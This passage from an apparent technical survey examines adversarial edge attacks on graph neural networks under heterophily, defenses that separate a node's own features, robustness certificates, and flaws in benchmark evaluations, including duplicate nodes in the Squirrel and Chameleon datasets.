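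The proof covers a single change made after training, against a two-layer linear GNN. It assumes that features reveal the class up to a uniform amount of noise, that every node has the same mix of neighbors, and that the model correctly classifies the node at the other end of the changed edge. It also assumes that nodes near the training nodes have equal degrees. Real graphs don't meet these conditions exactly.

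On a heterophilous graph the answer depends on degrees. Take $C$ classes, a target with $d$ links, and a node with $d_a$ links at the other end of the changed edge. If $d > C-2$, the direction can reverse once

$$d_a \ge \frac{(d+2)(C-1)}{d-C+2}.$$

If homophily is also low enough, the harmful changes are now those that link nodes of the same class or cut links between classes. In the marketplace, $C=2$ and $d=3$, so the threshold is 5/3, and any other seller with at least two links exceeds it. The attacker's best edge then joins two nodes with similar profiles, and the filters keep such edges. With five classes and a target with ten links, the threshold is almost seven.

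Zhu and colleagues checked the theory by running Nettack with one change per target. On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, all 424 effective changes made the graph more heterophilous, and all but one of them added a link. They also ran the attack on two other graphs. In FB100, a Facebook network with two classes, 53 percent of links join nodes of the same class, about what random linking would give. In Snap, a patent network with five classes, only 13 percent do. Nodes of different true classes were linked by 50 percent of the effective changes in FB100 and 65 percent in Snap, though all the effective changes linked nodes that the GCN had *predicted* to be in different classes. Nettack almost always chose false neighbors with only one or two links, so the experiment hardly tests the case in which the direction reverses.

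### Keeping a node's own features apart

A GCN mixes a node's own row with its neighbors' rows and then applies the same weights to the mixture. Zhu and colleagues recommend a design already common in GNNs for heterophilous graphs, which handles the two separately. GraphSAGE, for example, places the node's own row beside the average of its neighbors' rows:

$$h_v' = \sigma\left(\left[\,h_v \,;\, \text{mean}_{u \in N(v)}\, h_u\,\right] W\right).$$

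$N(v)$ is the set of neighbors of $v$, and each half of the longer row has its own part of the weights $W$. In the first layer, changing edges cannot alter the node's own half.

For a linear version, they gave a node's own features the weight $\alpha$ and the neighbors' average the weight $1-\alpha$. They proved that, on homophilous graphs, a harmful edge does less damage if $\alpha$ is above $1/(1+d_a)$, the value at which this layer matches an ordinary one. That range includes $\alpha=1$, where the layer ignores the neighbors and becomes an MLP. The theorem therefore shows only that relying less on the links is safer, not that the design makes better use of them.

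In the main experiments, Nettack poisoned the graph around 60 randomly chosen targets, making as many changes for each target as it had links. The table gives accuracy on these targets.

| Model | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked | FB100, clean | FB100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.8 | 18.3 | 56.1 | 0.0 |
| GraphSAGE | 82.2 | 36.7 | 60.0 | 33.9 |
| GNNGuard | 77.2 | 58.3 | 67.2 | 0.6 |
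| GCN with low-rank SVD | 75.6 | 53.3 | 50.6 | 41.7 |
| GraphSAGE with low-rank SVD | 77.2 | 71.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| MLP | 64.4 | 64.4 | 57.8 | 57.8 |

GNNGuard was the most accurate model on the clean FB100 targets, but it misclassified nearly all of them after an attack that wasn't adapted to it. The low-rank filter doesn't compare the features of linked nodes, which may be why it held up better on this graph.

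Separating a node's own features from its neighbors' doubled the GCN's accuracy on Cora under attack and added 18 points to the low-rank filter's accuracy on both graphs. With this separation, the filter beat the MLP by seven points on Cora and two on FB100, but it trailed the MLP by about three points on Citeseer and Snap.

None of these tests was adaptive, because Zhu and colleagues computed Nettack and Metattack on a substitute GCN and transferred the changes to the defended models. Their best models also include the low-rank filter, whose weakness at hubs Mujkanovic and colleagues found only by attacking it directly. A node's own features would probably limit the damage from a direct attack, but these experiments didn't measure by how much.

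The certificates in the same study are better evidence because they don't depend on the choice of attack. With randomized smoothing on Cora, the average correctly classified node had a guarantee against 1.8 deletions for the GCN, 2.4 for GraphSAGE and 8.5 for APPNP. For additions, the averages were 0.06, 0.13 and 1.86. APPNP gives each node's own prediction a fixed share of the result, and the size of that share probably explains its much larger gain. The smoothed APPNP was 72.0 percent accurate, slightly below the GCN's 74.4 but well above the 64.6 percent of an MLP on the full test set.

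### Perfect scores on Chameleon

Ngo and colleagues' 2026 benchmark includes two heterophilous graphs, Squirrel and Chameleon, whose nodes are Wikipedia articles sorted into five classes by monthly traffic. The attacks ranked very differently on these graphs than on the others. The table gives the average rank of each of the seven attacks against undefended models, where 1 is the most damaging.

| Attack | Homophilous graphs | Heterophilous graphs |
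|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 1.64 | 5.48 |
| FGA | 3.10 | 1.92 |
| L1D-RND (near-random) | 6.27 | 2.33 |

In evasion attacks limited to a single change on the Squirrel dataset, Nettack misled an undefended GCN on 1.9 percent of the targets, while PR-BCD misled it on 69.9 percent. Testing with only Nettack, still the most familiar local attack, would have made the GCN look almost immune.

GNNGuard's perfect score on Chameleon, mentioned earlier, held under every attack and at every budget, because it had deleted every edge and all the targets were nodes it already classified correctly. The misclassification rate $m$ therefore needs clean accuracy beside it. What an operator cares about is roughly

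$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx \text{clean accuracy} \times (1-m),$$

provided the targets are typical of the correctly classified nodes. On the original Squirrel graph, Platonov and colleagues measured 33.9 percent accuracy for a ResNet, a plain network that ignores the links, and 68.9 percent for FSGNN, a GNN designed for heterophily. An attack would have to mislead FSGNN on 51 percent of its correct nodes to bring it down to the ResNet's level. A table of misclassification rates alone would still put the ResNet first.

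On Squirrel, GNNGuard's misclassification rate was 35.73 percent under four of the seven attacks, at every budget from one to five changes and for both evasion and poisoning. A rate that doesn't vary with the size or timing of the attack probably doesn't measure the attack's effect. Since the model classified all the targets correctly before the attacks, a fault in the test seems the most likely explanation.

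RUNG did best overall. With one change under evasion, no attack misled it on more than 2.7 percent of the targets on either graph. Under poisoning, attacks with the same budget misled it on between 6 and 21 percent. Part of that increase may come from retraining, which can change a prediction near the decision boundary even if no edge has changed. Retraining on the clean graph would show how much. RUNG gives no weight to neighbors that differ by more than its threshold, so it too may be discarding many of the links on a heterophilous graph. The benchmark did not test RUNG or GNNGuard against an adaptive attack.

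The benchmark paper gives two incompatible interpretations of these low attack success rates. Its main text calls RUNG the best defense on heterophilous graphs, but an appendix calls it unstable there because its rate fell from 18.6 percent on homophilous graphs to 1.5 percent. The appendix also describes GRAND as deteriorating because its rate fell from 19.1 to 3.3 percent. But a lower attack success rate is good for the defender unless the model has stopped using the graph. Clean accuracy would help to settle whether it has.

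### Duplicate articles in Squirrel and Chameleon

Clean accuracy on these two graphs is unreliable. Platonov and colleagues found that 2,978 of Squirrel's 5,201 nodes and 1,387 of Chameleon's 2,277 are duplicates, with the same monthly traffic and outgoing links as another node. One group in Squirrel has 48 nodes with monthly traffic of 370,193 and the same 15 neighbors. Traffic determines the class, so all nodes in a group have the same label. If some of them are in the training set, a model can label the rest by matching their neighbors.

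GraphSAGE was 74.9 percent accurate on Chameleon's duplicate nodes and 46.2 percent accurate on its other nodes. Removing the duplicates changed the models' accuracies and their ranking.

| Model | Squirrel, original | Squirrel, filtered | Chameleon, original | Chameleon, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 39.1 | 39.5 | 50.2 | 40.9 |
| FSGNN | 68.9 | 35.9 | 77.9 | 40.6 |
| FAGCN | 47.6 | 41.1 | 64.2 | 41.9 |

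After filtering, FSGNN fell from first place among 17 models to tenth on Squirrel and fourth on Chameleon. On filtered Squirrel, the ResNet reached 36.6 percent accuracy without using any links, slightly more than FSGNN. FAGCN was the best model there, but an attack would reduce it to the ResNet's level by making it misclassify 11 percent of the nodes it had classified correctly. Discarding the graph lowers accuracy by less than five percentage points on filtered Squirrel, much less than on the original data.

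The node counts that Ngo and colleagues report match those of the original, unfiltered graphs. Because they attacked only correctly classified nodes, duplicates may be more common among their targets than in the graph. Judging from GraphSAGE's accuracies, duplicates make up about 72 percent of the nodes it classifies correctly on Chameleon. If a model recognizes duplicates by their matching lists of neighbors, changing one link may succeed because the lists no longer match, which reveals little about articles that have no duplicate. The zero for GNNGuard still shows that it deleted the edges, but the other rates and the ranking of attacks need to be measured again on the filtered graphs. So do *GARNET*'s results from 2022, which predate the filtered versions, and the gain from adversarial training on Squirrel.

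The original versions remain in use. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) calls their splits standard and uses them for its main results, but also reports accuracies on the filtered graphs. On the filtered graphs, a GCN reached 35.6 percent on Chameleon and 34.8 percent on Squirrel, while a model called GREAD reached 44.0 and 41.0 percent. The links therefore seem to contain some real information, but an attack has little accuracy to remove. The filtered Chameleon also has only 890 nodes, and the models' accuracies vary by several points between splits.

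Platonov and colleagues offer five other graphs. One of them, Roman-empire, links the words of a long Wikipedia article by order and grammar, and the task is to predict each word's grammatical role. A ResNet, which ignores the links, gets 65.9 percent, and a version of GAT that keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbors' gets 88.8. A robustness test can therefore measure how much of that gain of almost 23 points an attack removes. Tolokers, where the task is to predict which crowdworkers a platform has banned, is closer to fraud detection.

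Choosing such a graph by the share of links within classes can go wrong when one class dominates. In Questions, another of the five, 84 percent of links join users of the same class, but 97 percent of users belong to one class anyway. Adjusted homophily corrects for this:

$$h_{\text{adj}} = \frac{h - e}{1 - e},$$

where $h$ is the share of links within classes and $e$ is the share expected if links were random but every node kept its degree. For Questions it is 0.02, so the links show almost no tendency to join users of the same class. Fraud data are often just as lopsided, and a high raw share there doesn't justify using a similarity filter.
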